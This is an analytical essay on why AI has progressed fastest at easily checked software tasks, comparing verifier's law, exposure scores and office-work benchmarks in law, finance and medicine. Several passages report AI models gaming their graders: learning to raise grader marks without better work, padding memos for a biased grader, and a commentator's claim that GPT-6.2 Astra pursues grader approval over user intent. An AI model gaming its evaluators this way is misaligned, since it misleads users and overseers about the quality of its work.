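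5. The software adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the choices made in successful attempts become slightly more likely, and those made in failed attempts slightly less likely.
6. The process starts again with another broken program.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that program. Developers therefore need tasks that the model completes only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

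Answers also need to be quick to check. Ten thousand tasks with eight attempts each produce 80,000 answers. If a test takes ten seconds, one computer can check them all in about nine days, and a hundred computers can do it in just over two hours. If a lawyer needs an hour to assess each answer, the same job takes about 40 years of full-time work.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalized the idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make training easier, which the table applies to a program repair and a piece of legal advice.

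| Property | Repairing a program | Advising a client to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree on what a good answer is | Mostly | Often not |
| Each check takes seconds | Yes | No, and the answer may never become clear |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Only as many as there are lawyers to read them |
| The check follows quality closely | Partly, since poor code can pass | Weakly, since good advice can turn out badly |
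| It is easy to rank answers from better to worse | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Lawyers can rank them but may disagree |

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular. So there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have done well on those too. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to disprove, because anyone can say afterwards that a task AI failed at was not solvable. His more testable prediction is that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

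A profession can make some tasks easier to verify by developing ways to check them. Reading a long program to check it is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of attempts. A kind of legal work that can't be checked today may likewise be checkable in two years, so a forecast that assumes it will stay uncheckable could be wrong.

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, makes a similar claim by comparing AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would change a job was whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with typing and bookkeeping. He thinks the best predictor now is whether a computer can verify the result. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward.

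He has since added a condition. In an interview he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he explained AI's uneven abilities as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" On this view, the two rival explanations of progress in software are both partly right. Easy checking makes fast progress possible, but an AI company still has to decide that the work is worth the effort.

### A test inside software

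Law differs from software in many ways at once, including its tools, its public records and how much AI developers know about it. Comparing different tasks within software keeps most of these the same. Greenblatt compared such tasks in early 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering).

He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents could test their work with little effort as they went. After one or two hours of written guidance from him, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They sometimes set poor priorities or declared themselves finished too early, but these mistakes did little lasting damage because the agents could keep testing and correcting the programs.

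Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. He thought the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies was a third to half as long as on METR's.

With time horizons doubling every four months, a 20-fold gap is about 17 months of progress. The gap between the easily checked tasks and ordinary company work would be 40-fold to 60-fold, or 21 to 24 months. METR found a similar gap between software and computer use in 2025, so tasks within one profession can differ as much as tasks in different fields. These figures are one person's rough estimates, though, and Greenblatt thinks the 20-fold gap could easily be more than 100-fold. He also thinks progress on the easily checked tasks is speeding up, in which case the gap would keep growing.

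Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, provides independent evidence. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would have taken 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and every model failed the most complex programs.

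The original programs are public, so the models may have memorised parts of them. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, because AI rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed to rebuild some that did. A reply from METR's side to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* conceded that the new tasks were less representative than METR's existing ones, and that AI seemed to have partly saturated them while they were still in development. These problems make the benchmark less useful for extending METR's trend, but the early saturation supports Greenblatt's view that exact checks make long tasks unusually easy for AI.

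Checks that are easy to run help twice, when developers train the model and when the agent tests its own work. Greenblatt thinks AI is far ahead on tasks the agent can check itself, and that its performance on tasks only the developer can check during training is much closer to its performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. *Rethinking Verifiability* similarly distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a mathematics problem that can be checked only with the answer key. A company could train a legal model to predict the verdicts of closed cases, but an agent working on an open case has no verdict to test its work against. If Greenblatt is right, even a perfect archive of past cases would help AI in law much less than tests have helped it in software.

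This comparison doesn't show that ease of checking explains the whole gap, because the easily checked tasks also had precise specifications. Writing an exact test requires first deciding what the program should do.

Code quality provides a simpler comparison, because the same code can pass its tests and still be badly written. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Karpathy describes AI-written code that works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. Models have therefore improved more at the part of programming that a computer can score than at the rest, even though the developers and the public code are the same for both.

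### Written criteria and AI graders

Most office work has no exact test, but developers can write criteria and have a second model mark the answers. A memo about a lease might earn three points for finding the clause that lets the tenant leave early, three for the right notice period, two for citing the right law and two for clear advice. The total serves as the reward. Karpathy believes that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing, a council of AI judges might give reasonable results.

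How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes. Suppose it wrongly judges one memo in three, at random. Good memos then pass 67% of the time and bad ones 33%, so training still favours good memos, though the difference in average reward is only a third of what a perfect grader would give. The developer can make up for this with more attempts. Consistent mistakes are worse, because a grader that scores long memos too highly will train the model to write long memos, and further training will exaggerate the fault.

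Developers could identify which kind of mistake they have by comparing the grader's marks with lawyers' marks before and after training. If the grader's marks rise but the lawyers' don't, the model has learned to get higher marks without doing better work. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models. Written criteria at least make better use of experts' time, since a lawyer who spends an hour marking a memo has checked one attempt, while good criteria can be used to check thousands.

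### Whether skills carry over

AI could also improve at law without checks specific to law, if a model that learns to plan and correct itself in programming can do the same with a contract. Karpathy doesn't count on this, and writes that AI has to learn unverifiable skills through imitation or generalisation, "fingers crossed". According to *AI insights*, a set of notes on his remarks, he has also complained that models that can work on code for hours still tell the same joke about atoms they told years ago.

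Greenblatt thinks AI has poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that training a model to have better taste in one field doesn't improve its taste much in others. Where developers have done little reinforcement learning, he suspects progress comes mostly from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. He guesses that this stage improves a third to half as fast as AI overall. If overall ability doubles every four months, ability in such fields would double every 8 to 12 months. Over two years, it would grow four- to eightfold, compared with 64-fold for overall ability. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody measures taste in doublings.

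Greenblatt and Karpathy argue mostly from their own experience. Mertens and colleagues' broader survey suggests that models also improve at work without exact tests. But this doesn't show that skills carried over from programming, because AI companies were also paying professionals for feedback on such work. To isolate the effect of programming, researchers could take two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and have lawyers compare memos from both without knowing which copy wrote which.

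### Work that is easy to check but slow to improve

Some work produces clear results, but slowly. Wei mentions a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. Self-driving is similar because crashes are obvious but rare, and every road test takes time and puts people at risk. These cases fit verifier's law, which requires checks to be fast and plentiful, but they disprove the claim that AI quickly masters anything with a right answer.

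The video game Angry Birds is a better counterexample, since it gives an instant score and AI still took longer to master it than researchers expected. Greenblatt found another in AI research when he gave agents a hard problem on which progress was easy to measure. They made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days or slightly over a week. They mostly made small adjustments and were bad at finding new ideas or choosing between them. However, people had already optimised the starting point, so few easy gains were left.

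Checks that take little time and effort seem to help most when an agent can reach a good answer through many small corrections. An agent could fix the cross-references in a contract this way, but it might never find a new legal argument.

### Other features that software has

Software has other advantages that could explain AI's progress there. To separate the effect of each advantage from that of verifiability, a forecaster needs a case that has only one of the two.

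| Feature of software | How to measure it in another field | A case that separates it from verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many public examples | The amount of published work of the same kind | Programs in Ada, a language with few public examples but the same tests |
| Work done wholly on a computer | The share of tasks that need no physical presence | Editing books, which is digital but hard to check |
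| Mistakes that cost little | Typical damages or insurance premiums | Air traffic control, where feedback is quick but mistakes can kill |
| Little unwritten context | How much worse a competent outsider does than the usual professional | Tax returns, where the sums are checkable but the client may forget to mention income |
| Developers who know the work | The share of AI company staff who have done the job | AI research, which developers know well but often find expensive to check |
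| Commercial interest | Spending on training tasks and expert feedback | Angry Birds, which has an instant score but little commercial value |

Public examples seem to matter separately from verifiability. Karpathy says that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 partly because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to its training. Chess was no easier to check than before, so verifiability cannot explain the improvement. Epoch AI now runs each MirrorCode program in two languages, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada. The tests are the same, so a difference in scores would give a rough measure of how much public examples help. Law has plenty of published judgments, but many contracts and most advice to clients are private.

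AI research is the most useful case for separating the effect of verifiability from the effects of developers' expertise and interest. AI companies understand this work better than any other and have strong reasons to automate it. Yet Greenblatt's agents could do only fairly simple safety research projects that might take a person between a day and a few weeks, and he names poor judgement as the biggest obstacle. The same setup did months of work on easily tested programs. This evidence comes from one researcher's projects, but it suggests that expertise and investment are not enough without easy ways to check the work. It also suggests that Shumer's explanation, that AI companies chose to work on code first, is incomplete.

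The severity of mistakes affects when people can use AI more than it affects how fast AI learns. A model can practise on simulated aircraft, where crashes hurt no one, even though no airport would let it practise on real ones. A forecaster can therefore give this feature little weight when predicting AI's test scores in medicine, but should give it a lot when predicting unsupervised use.

People disagree most about unwritten context. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge learned on the job, so developers can't automate even one job by training a model in a fixed set of skills. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi agrees that outside coding, missing context and trouble operating computers hold AI back more than a lack of intelligence, but he thinks people could fix much of this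 quickly if they tried. A law firm could test this by giving an agent and an outside lawyer everything it has in writing about a client, then comparing their advice with that of the client's usual lawyer. If the agent did much worse than the outside lawyer, missing context would not be the main problem.

### Occupational exposure scores

Economists also compare fields by rating the tasks that make up each occupation. An *exposure score* combines these ratings to show how much of the occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most recent scores use O*NET, a US government database of nearly 900 occupations and more than 17,000 tasks.

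Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known early scores in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, with lower-paid jobs at greater risk.

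In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated work tasks by whether AI could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task's exposure score is 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. They found that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

Other scores use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, cite its 2025 finding that 36% of American occupations were using Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. They also describe a later score by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, which counts a task only if at least 100 queries in the sample concerned it and Eloundou's rating is at least 0.5. Each task that counts gets

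task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is automated

so a task scores 0.5 if people only use Claude as an assistant and 1 if they always hand the work over. The average occupation scored only 0.08.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated how suitable tasks are for reinforcement learning, which makes theirs the closest of these scores to a measure of verifiability. A language model first gives a score of 0 to any task that requires a body, which removes 44% of tasks. It marks the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how to verify the result, whether a computer can simulate the work and how soon feedback arrives. Then

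task score = (average mark − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

### One occupation scored three ways

Suppose a clerk in a law office handles house sales and has only four tasks. The ratings in the table are invented, but the calculations follow the three methods. The average weights each task by importance, although Massenkoff and McCrory weight tasks by time.

| Task | Importance | Eloundou and colleagues | Massenkoff and McCrory | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
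| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out the tax and fees | 5 | 0.5 (needs extra software) | 0.8 (60% automated) | 75 (average mark 7.75) |
| Write routine letters | 4 | 1 (needs only a language model) | 0 (too few queries) | 50 (average mark 5.5) |
| Settle a dispute between buyer and seller | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 (average mark 3.25) |
| Hand over the keys | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (needs a body) |
| Weighted average | | 0.43 | 0.27 | 45 |

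The first average, for example, is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 15, or 0.43. The first and last methods give the clerk similar overall scores but rank different tasks highest. Eloundou's method ranks writing letters highest because a language model can save time on it immediately, while the other ranks working out the tax highest because a computer can check the answer.

The same thing happens with real occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found a correlation of 0.91 between their scores and Eloundou's across all occupations. It fell to 0.38 when they left out physical tasks, and to −0.10 against the ratings that Eloundou's team had collected from people. The two methods therefore agree mainly that AI can't do physical work such as washing dishes or laying bricks. Among office professions, where a forecaster needs the most help, they measure largely different things.

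In these scores, clerical and financial occupations are the most like software. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56, office support 53, and business and finance 50. Tax preparers score 71. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers rank much higher here than in Eloundou's scores, because their work involves little writing but gives quick, measurable feedback.

Averaging the eight marks is hard to justify if easy verification is essential. A task with the top mark on seven features and the bottom mark for verification would still score 87.5. This may partly explain why mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, although the rating instructions cite the results of psychotherapy as an example of something professionals dispute. Physical jobs also pull the median down, so scoring above it doesn't mean much. Forecasters can learn more from the separate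 marks for verification and simulation than from the overall score.

Scores can also depend on the rater. Three language models gave the occupations very similar scores on this index. But in a study cited by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, three other models using Eloundou's instructions agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. A systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found that different methods often lead to contradictory conclusions.

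### How well the scores have predicted AI use

The early scores were a poor guide to language models. Frey and Osborne rated low-paid jobs as most at risk, but Steele and Cruz found that in scores published since 2020, exposure tends to rise with pay. Karpathy's history offers an explanation. Computers in 2013 were still best at work that people could reduce to rules, so a score that was right about them could still be wrong about later technology.

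Newer exposure scores match AI adoption better. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, since updated) rates occupations at four stages of AI, from before chatbots to today's agents. Exposure to the earliest stage does not explain who uses generative AI now, but Eloundou's 2023 score follows adoption closely. Eloundou's team published before most of that adoption happened, so the score was a successful forecast. The increase in exposure that Dominski and colleagues calculated also matches reported adoption, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting because recent language models did the rating, and their training data could have included the outcome.

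Some of this success may come from predicting who uses computers in general. In a sample of 5,762 workers, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that those at the top of an exposure ranking were roughly 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than those at the bottom. Among workers who used other workplace technology to the same extent, the gap was about 15 points. About a third of the original gap therefore reflected use of other technology.

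Scores based on actual use aren't a fully independent test. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that a score combining use with theoretical exposure isn't independent evidence of adoption. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory's score leaves out any task that Eloundou's team rated below 0.5, so some of its agreement with Eloundou's is built in. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) adds that one company's users are not typical of the economy, and that records of use can badly understate what AI can do in professions that adopt it slowly. A low score for law might mean that AI does legal work badly, or that law firms don't let their staff use Claude.

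Predicting AI use is also easier than predicting its effect on jobs. Dominski and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2026, total employment did not fall in the occupations whose exposure to AI rose most. The number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for every 12 points of added exposure, but remote work may explain up to half of that. Most of the decline was in office support, particularly customer service. Technical occupations contributed little, even though AI had improved most at their work.

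## Evidence from law, finance, medicine and other office work

If the causes of progress in software also apply to other fields, AI scores in those fields should already be rising similarly. Forecasters could hardly check this before autumn 2025, because the best-known benchmarks tested programming, mathematics or exam knowledge. Then two broad tests of paid office work came out within weeks of each other. The best model's work matched or beat a professional's almost half the time in OpenAI's GDPval, but the best agent's work did so on only one project in forty in the Remote Labor Index.

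### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American output. These are the occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector, among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

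*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quotation. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation judged the results. They saw the request and the files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work won or tied. The judging was not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

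Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. CoinGeek gives GPT-5's score as 38.8%, and Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, which was about 15 months old at the time. OpenAI ran the test itself, but a competitor's model came first, which is some reassurance. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

A system exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, because ties count in the AI's favour. It would win and lose equally often, so

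score at equal quality = (1 + share of ties) ÷ 2

With 14% ties, the figure is 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still behind the professionals in 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro was well ahead of them a few months later, at least on these tasks.

Some of the early losses had simple causes. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the researchers prompted it to check its work, partly by viewing its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply a promised file. Fixing faults like these gives a one-time gain, so the rise from 47.6% to 74% probably overstates how fast the underlying ability was growing.

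The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. The request includes all the context the AI needs, and scores fell when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of it out. They also excluded work that involves personal data, specialised company software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. A smaller problem, which Brand and Burnham noticed, is that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened.

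OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a successor with longer projects, for its own use. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain is on different tasks, so it can't be added to the 74%, and the series of comparable scores ends in February 2026.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects that clients had already paid freelancers on the website Upwork to do. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The researchers work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a think tank that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI. They kept 240 of 550 projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half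 took less than 12, and the median price was $200.

In one project in the index, the freelancer had to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. In another, the client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The index excludes physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take months to appear. Evaluators also had to be able to judge each project by looking or listening, so the index has a lot of design, video and audio work and little that resembles legal work.

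Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

| Date | Best agent | Share of projects done at least as well as the freelancer | Set-up |
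| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Up to $30 per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150 per project, with a second agent as critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Up to 24 hours per project |

The set-up improved along with the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July version, which gave agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A critic opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it passed or the money ran out. The researchers found that this improved results, but didn't report by how much.

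Better conditions can't explain the whole rise to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of set-up, with $50 per project, and scored 8.3% and 6.3%. Fable 5's larger budget mostly made up for its higher prices. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that an earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects, because the US government had restricted access to Fable 5. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have led with 14.6%.

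The November figure comes from a Dutch news site's report of the ranking, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), and depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, the day before the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which may partly reflect a change in scaffold or budget. The second-best score is a safer guide to the general trend, and it rose from 8.3% to 21.3% in four months.

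The Center for AI Safety says the record score doubles every three months. That fits the first year, but Welingelichte Kringen points out that the pace can't last. One more doubling would already take the score to 83%.

### Why the two tests disagreed

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap at launch did not come from testing different models, although GPT-5.2 had a lower reasoning setting in the second test. The judging rules don't explain much of the gap either, because both tests compare AI work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

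The freelance projects take about four times as long on average, which Brand and Burnham gave as one reason for the low scores. But the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the agents did no worse on the long ones. The agents failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long programming jobs within minutes. The researchers therefore do not convert the scores into time horizons.

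Poor scaffolds contributed to the low scores. In the first round, agents in the researchers' own scaffolds had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more time and better software.

The main remaining explanation is that the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document or a spreadsheet, while the freelance projects often end in something a client looks at or listens to. Evaluators marked 46% of the early failures as poor quality, often childlike, and 36% as incomplete. In one later project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the picture should have shown its 3D model, which was crude and unfinished. The early successes included report writing and finding data, which are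 close to GDPval's tasks. The two tests may therefore have agreed better about ordinary office work than their headline scores suggest.

The same score can also be worth more in one test than in the other. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved by a professional who tries the AI first and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. With a single attempt, and ignoring the model's own running time, the calculation is

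expected hours = hours to review + (1 − share acceptable) × hours to do it alone

Suppose a reviewer spends one hour checking the AI's work, always recognises bad work, and then does the task by hand if the work is bad. For a seven-hour GDPval task, the AI saves time if more than about 14% of its results (one in seven) are acceptable. GPT-4o, at 13.7%, fell just short. If 47.6% are acceptable, the expected time falls to 4.7 hours, and at 74% it falls to 2.8. For a 29-hour freelance project, the threshold is 3.4%, so the Remote Labor Index's launch score of 2.5% meant a small loss of time. At 41.3%, the expected time is 18 hours. A field can therefore go from no use to substantial use of AI while most of the AI's attempts still fail, if checking is much quicker than doing the work.

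### Law

The best-documented test of agents in law, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), also covers investment banking and management consulting. People from the three professions wrote its 480 tasks. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues work for Mercor, which sells professionals' feedback to AI companies and so benefits if those companies think professional work is important and unsolved.

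In one legal task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The relevant documents are mixed in with files about another client and articles on other countries' privacy laws, so the agent has to search for them, which GDPval hardly requires. The tasks take a professional about two hours on average, and around 90% end in a written answer.

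An AI judge checks the agent's answer against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). This rule lowers scores a great deal. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about 35% of the time. A lawyer might still find many of the failed answers useful, although she would have to find what they missed herself.

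The best score rose from 24% in January 2026, by Gemini 3 Flash, to 30% in February, by Claude Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham suspect that both scores are too low because the scaffold offers 79 special tools, many of which only do things a model could do with ordinary Python. One month is too short to establish a trend, and extending the series is difficult because the test keeps changing. *Is Bash All You Need?* used a version fixed in June, its own scaffold and each model's default reasoning setting, while the public ranking used the latest version and maximum reasoning. The paper warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

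AI judges can also distort a trend. The Center for AI Safety built one to grade the freelance projects and adjusted its strictness until it agreed with people about four earlier systems, passing about 3% of the systems' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% passed by people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A forecaster relying on it would have seen a sixfold rise in the pass rate, while the rate based on human judgments rose about two to two and a half times. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

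Legal answers are easier for an AI to judge than 3D models, because most of the APEX-Agents criteria are facts that it can look for in a text. Relying on AI judges is riskier if developers train models to satisfy them. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but a law firm could test it cheaply by having its own lawyers mark a sample of the answers.

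A newer legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, is stricter about mistakes. The agent must find facts in several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and an invented citation or other serious factual error reduces its score on the main measure to zero. In November 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. If so, Fable 5.2 passed less than half the time. The claim would be true if Fable 5.2 passed 2% of the time and Astra 5%, or if they passed 40% and 90%, and a law firm would draw very different conclusions in each case.

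GDPval gives only indirect evidence about law. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did worse in occupations where people build relationships slowly or have to work out what a client really wants. That describes much legal advice, though not tasks such as checking a standard lease.

### Finance and accounting

Finance should be easier to automate than law if ease of checking is what matters, because the arithmetic in a spreadsheet is easy to check. APEX-Agents could in principle test this, because it has equal numbers of banking and legal tasks. One banking task is to calculate what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth if it became a property investment trust. But the 24% and 30% are averages over all three professions, so they don't show whether scores were higher in banking than in law.

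AA-AnalystAgent, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to everyday financial work. Its questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, are about real spreadsheets and reports. The hard part is choosing the right figures from the source files. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions.

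The model's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong all five times, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once. The strict measure, which requires all five answers to be correct, is more useful to an accountant, who can't tell which of the five is wrong. But it makes the result hard to compare with SWE-bench Verified, where the records count one attempt per problem.

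This score is also a single point in time. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences", which is a claim about rank, not the rate of progress. The evidence for accounting is even less direct. Finding a figure in a report is part of an audit, but an auditor also has to decide whether the figure is true, and may need to ask the client for documents that are not in the files. These tests therefore can't confirm the theory of verifiability's clear prediction that AI will progress fast in accounting, at least on tax returns and ledgers.

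### Medicine

Part of medicine was, by one measure, years ahead of software. CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at finding pneumonia in 2017, while the best model in 2023 solved only about 2% of SWE-bench. CheXNet's early success fits the verifiability account, because developers had thousands of images with known diagnoses to train on, but it is a poor precedent for an agent that has to manage a patient's care.

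GDPval covers health care, but to keep its tasks manageable it excludes physical work, conversations and identifiable personal information. An ordinary consultation involves all three, so GDPval leaves out much of what doctors and nurses do. A rise in its overall score may mean that AI has become better at writing a clinic's procedures, so it isn't reliable evidence of progress in diagnosis.

To compare medicine fairly with software, clinicians would have to grade AI on the same realistic cases at several dates and report dangerous mistakes separately. A model that gives excellent advice in 98 cases and fatal advice in two would have a higher average score than one that gives mediocre but safe advice in all 100, but no hospital would choose the first model. A rule like the one in Harvey LAB-AA, where a serious error cancels everything else, would suit medicine better than an average. Without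 repeated grading of this kind, these benchmarks can't show whether AI progress in medical work as a whole is following the same path as in software.

### Other office work

The leading models rank differently across newer tests of general office work. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the top scores were 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 was only ten points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on that test, but did twice as well as it on the Remote Labor Index. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional assignments, OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, though the comparison is slightly uneven because Fable 5.2's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

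These tests rank the models differently, which suggests that they don't all measure a single ability to do office work, though differences in scaffold and reasoning settings may cause some of the disagreement. A forecaster should be wary of treating any one of them as a measure of progress in office work generally.

Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own research (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of an employee. One research organisation isn't typical of employers, but the result is what one would expect if benchmark tasks are easier than real ones because they come with all the necessary context.

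### The dates beside software's

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% in August 2024 to about 81% at the end of 2025. The table shows when the best score on each test first reached similar levels. The dates are approximate because nobody tested every model as it came out.

| Best score | SWE-bench Verified (software) | GDPval (44 occupations) | Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | APEX-Agents (law, banking, consulting) |
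| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | Before August 2024 | Between mid-2024 and September 2025 | July 2026 | Before January 2026 |
| 30% | By August 2024 | By September 2025 | Between July and November 2026 | February 2026 |
| 40% | Autumn 2024 | By September 2025 | November 2026 | Not by February 2026 |
| 55% | November 2024 | Between September 2025 and February 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Not by February 2026 |
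| 74% | August 2025 | By February 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Not by February 2026 |

GDPval scores reached 40% up to a year after software scores did, and Remote Labor Index scores reached it about two years after. GDPval scores reached 74% at most six months after software scores. The table has no columns for medicine and accounting because the tests above don't have separate scores for them at two dates.

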